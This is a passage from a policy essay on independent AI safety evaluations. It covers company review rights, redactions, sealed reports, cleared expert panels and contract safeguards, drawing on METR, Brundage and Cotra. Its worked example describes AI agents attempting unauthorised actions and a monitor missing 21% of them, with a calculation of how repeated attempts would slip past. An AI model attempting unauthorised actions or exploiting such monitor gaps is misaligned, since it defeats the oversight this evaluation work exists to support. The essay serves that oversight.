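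Changes of scope need a more careful rule, because an evaluator often discovers midway that it asked the wrong question. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more data after they pointed out gaps in their drafts, which METR (2026) believes greatly strengthened the work. An evaluator should be free to widen its questions and request more evidence. If the company narrows the questions, the evaluator should disclose in the report what the company excluded and why. Brundage and colleagues would put this information, along with any refusal of access, in a standard section of every report. The case for this rule rests on a few examples and on the obvious danger that a company will withdraw a question once it can predict the answer.

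### From draft to release

Suppose the evaluator in the opening example has run 20 tests. In each test, an agent tried something unauthorised, and the monitor missed four of the 20 attempts. The draft describes the monitor as unreliable, gives a miss rate of 20% and explains how the monitor chooses which actions to check. The company has three weeks to comment and makes four requests.

The company first asks for a factual correction, pointing out that one of the misses happened while the monitor was down for planned maintenance. The evaluator confirms this in the maintenance records and drops the test, which leaves three misses in 19 tests, or 16%. But the company had no reason to look for mistakes in its own favour, so the evaluator rechecks the successes too. In one of them, an employee, not the monitor, had noticed the action. The final count is therefore four misses in 19 tests, or 21%,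 slightly worse than in the draft. If other agents kept working during the maintenance, the evaluator also needs to report that nothing was monitoring them.

The company also asks the evaluator to remove the explanation of how the monitor chooses which actions to check. The evaluator agrees because the explanation is a trade secret, one of the categories listed in the contract. Readers see a marked gap with a short description of what was removed, and the redaction statement confirms that the removal doesn't affect the result. Such a description can still be useful. OpenAI had the Hugging Face investigators remove exact counts of how often the agents' computing environments had reset, but Wijk and colleagues still reported that the resets came in waves and warned readers that they might have rounded the counts.

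Next, the company wants to delete the 21% because the figure comes from confidential logs. The evaluator refuses because the contract protects only the secrets it lists. The company then argues that the number would help attackers plan. This argument has some merit, because if each attempt had an independent 21% chance of going unnoticed, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 91% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. The neutral reviewer, who has five working days to decide, finds that an attacker would learn nearly as much from the word "unreliable" and keeps the number in the report. If the reviewer had agreed with the company, the report would have kept its conclusion, with a note in the redaction statement that an important figure was missing.

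Finally, the company asks to soften the sentence to say that the monitor "performs well overall, with room to improve". The evaluator asks what is wrong with the original. The company correctly answers that 19 tests are very few, since the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The evaluator adds this range but keeps its judgement, because even a 6% miss rate would be too high for a company that relies on the monitor alone. The company can use its preferred sentence in its reply.

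The published passage reads:

> The monitor is unreliable. In 19 valid tests it missed four unauthorised actions (21%). With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. [Trade secret removed: how the monitor chooses which actions to check.]

Readers also see the company's reply and a log of its four requests, with the evaluator's response to each. If the company could have made all four changes itself, readers would have learned only that the monitor performs well overall, with room to improve.

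### How the safeguards can fail

The evaluator could respond firmly to those requests because its contract gave it the right to, and doing so without such a contract would be risky. Several safeguards can help, though each has a weakness.

Before starting work, the evaluator can publish the company's name, the questions, the period it will examine and the report's due date. Readers will then notice if no report appears. A company can get around this by commissioning a confidential trial run and agreeing to the public evaluation only if the trial goes well, so the announcement should disclose any earlier outside evaluation of the same system. Evaluators should also keep a public list of overdue reports so that readers don't have to remember the announcement.

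Publishing the contract's terms lets readers see which review rights the company had. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI agreed at the outset that the Hugging Face investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level. Such a summary can leave out an awkward clause, so publishing the exact wording of the review clauses is better. The two sides should also confirm that no informal understanding changes those clauses. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's detailed scope may often have to stay private, but argue that readers need to know who carried out the assessment, when, why and how.

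A log of requested changes would have helped readers of the Hugging Face report, who know that OpenAI's comments affected its emphasis and tone but not which passages changed. Brundage and colleagues propose documenting the company's responses and including them in the final record where appropriate. However, a log would not capture informal hints or anything the evaluator was afraid to write. Companies might also hold back valid corrections if journalists treat every entry as interference. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number and type of requests and the evaluator's decisions, while a neutral reviewer keeps the full log.

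Redaction statements give evaluators some bargaining power. The statement at the top of the Hugging Face report would have shown whether OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it. A company that rejects every description risks a warning there. But the evaluator has to be willing to embarrass its host, and it decides for itself what is important. The statement would be more credible if a neutral reviewer who had read both the original and redacted versions also signed it.

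That reviewer, or a regulator, could also hold a full copy of the report. The company then couldn't dispute what the unredacted version contained, and someone could check whether the redactions were fair. But every extra copy is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

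A safer option is to keep the full copy at the company and give the outside body only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the report would change the code, so an inspector could later check that the copy was the original. The hash doesn't help if the company deletes the file, so the contract should treat a missing copy as a breach. Giving a regulator the full copy also achieves little if the regulator never reads it.

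Publication by default means the evaluator may publish once the deadline passes, even if the company hasn't replied. The clause has to survive the end of the contract, or the company could escape it by cancelling the evaluation. A company might also seek a court order on the last day to block publication. James Kahn had a university to defend him, but a small evaluator would need insurance or a legal defence fund for similar protection.

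The last safeguard is to keep payment and access from depending on the result. Brundage and colleagues think banning payment by results is not enough, and want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund, initially financed by the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so someone else should choose the evaluators, preferably at random, as in the Gujarat experiment.

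Access matters more than money to an evaluator that accepts no fees. A contract could guarantee access for two years and let the company end it early only by publishing a reason. The company could still answer questions slowly or stop inviting the evaluator to useful meetings. The evaluator should be free to report such problems, although they may be hard to prove.

### When the decisive evidence has to stay secret

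In the monitoring example, the evaluator could remove the secret and keep the finding. That is impossible when the secret is the main evidence, as it largely was in METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The evidence might also be a working method for making a dangerous pathogen, which nobody should publish. There are three main ways to handle such cases.

| Option | Who sees the decisive evidence | What the public learns at once | How it can fail |
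|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed report | Nobody else until a set date or event | That the report exists | Nobody has the power or the interest to open it |
| Cleared panel | A few independent experts | Whether they agree with the evaluator | The company picks friendly members, or a member leaks |
| Published conclusion with stated confidence | Only the evaluator and the company | The answer, and how sure the evaluator is | Readers can't check the evaluator's judgement |

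A sealed report is useful mainly for assigning blame later. It might show in 2030 that a company knew about a risk in 2026, and the prospect of being exposed gives the company some reason to behave well now. But it doesn't help a government that has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release.

A published conclusion is more useful for that decision, provided the evaluator explains how sure it is. The evaluator should give a range, state the main assumptions, and say whether the secret evidence made the risk look higher or lower than the public evidence did. METR's reviewers, for example, reported that Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested. The evaluator should also state the conditions under which the conclusion holds, and the conclusion should lapse automatically when those conditions change, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for every finding.

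Brundage and colleagues also make a good case for relying on confidential checks. Many safety details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more documents would not by itself tell most readers whether a company is safe. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict controls. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read one company's secrets but must stay out of business decisions where it could misuse them. Anthropic similarly says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own understanding.

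New technology may reduce how much either side has to reveal. Brundage and colleagues mention that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined software that runs evaluations in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip. The aim is to let the evaluator test a model without seeing its inner workings, and without the company seeing the test questions. So far the trials have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

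Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks talk of confidential verification is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute cleanly. Cotra concludes that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could make the difficult scientific judgements themselves.

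Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn about each other's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves. Legal and social barriers between competitors make this hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a disaster but have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate over standards. Everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would benefit less from choosing a friendly one.

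The third benefit is the most relevant to review rights, because an evaluator that publishes only a verdict can be careless or too polite for years before anyone notices. The first benefit carries a risk, because details that help a competitor copy a safety method may also help it build a more powerful model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its November redactions. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some intellectual property, and notes that the Hugging Face team didn't publish its code or the instructions it gave to its AI analysts. Even so, Cotra tells careful readers of that report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That slightly overstates how well readers can judge the findings, since they got only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

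The two positions conflict less once we separate factual checks from judgements. Whether a monitor was switched on during every training run is a factual question with an agreed method, so a competent auditor can answer it in secret and a second auditor can repeat the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also stressed that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Cotra's argument is much stronger for judgements such as how soon AI will take over AI research, where two honest experts may read the same data differently.

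When a judgement rests on secret evidence, the best option is probably to publish the conclusion and have it checked by a panel cleared to see the evidence. Each member should write down an estimate before seeing the evaluator's, and the panel should publish the full range. If the evaluator's estimate is 2 and the panel's estimates run from 1.2 to 3, readers learn that the evidence is ambiguous without seeing any of it. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report is a small precedent, since METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. But no AI company has tried a full panel, so this recommendation is based more on reasoning than on experience.

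Finding panel members will be difficult because many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies or recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they examine, and suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Cost is a smaller obstacle. They estimate, very roughly, that even a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a few weeks of a panel's time would be affordable.

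Redactions of dangerous evidence and commercially valuable evidence also need different time limits. Instructions for making a pathogen may have to stay secret indefinitely, and the public loses little by not having them. But most trade secrets lose their value as technology advances, so a panel could review commercial redactions every year and restore whatever no longer needs protection.

### Would strict terms end voluntary access?

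While evaluation is voluntary, companies could respond to a strict contract by refusing to let evaluators in. There would then be no findings, and the public may be worse off than under a weak contract.

Developers have recently shown some willingness to give up approval rights. Four took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* without a right to approve it, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk assessments in October. But the pilot's other terms were lenient, so the four companies' participation doesn't show that developers would accept every safeguard at once.

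Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they agreed on minimum terms, as the leading medical journals did with trial registration. They can also discourage refusal. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. An AI evaluator could publish the questions it asked and the names of the companies that declined to answer. This works only while refusals are unusual, because customers would have no reason to single out one developer if every developer refused.

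An evaluator that can't get all the terms it wants should give up detail first. It can work on the company's premises, accept a limit on quotations, or agree to a longer delay for security flaws, and readers will still get its conclusion. It should insist on public notice, the final say over its conclusions, and the right to disclose that the company removed something important, because without these readers may not realise that they are missing anything.

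Even a narrow report is sometimes valuable because it comes quickly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR recommends investigating serious AI incidents thoroughly, which could take months, but sees a role for shorter investigations that establish the basic facts first. In the Hugging Face attack, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. In such a case, publishing a limited account by outsiders is better than waiting for a perfect one, provided the public can see what it left out.

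A limited report is also worth having if the evaluator wrote it freely, even if the company could have blocked its release. An accurate favourable report is still accurate when the company has blocked less favourable ones. Readers learn something about that company from it, but nothing about companies that published no report. If the company can also edit the wording, readers can no longer rely on a favourable report, because it may have been unfavourable before the edits. An evaluator should therefore refuse terms that let the company both block and edit a report.

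The evaluator should also decline the audit if its access is too shallow to find the problem and the company plans to advertise a clean result. A day of testing on the public version of a model can't show that the company's internal monitoring works, and a disclaimer in the report won't stop the company's marketing from suggesting that it does. The contract can reduce this risk by requiring the company to quote the report's limits whenever it quotes the conclusion.

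If an evaluator accepts weak terms to get started, it should accept them for one report only and publish the terms it will require for the next. METR's approval arrangement with OpenAI was easier to defend as an experiment in 2025 than in June 2026, after OpenAI had already taken part in a larger project without that arrangement.
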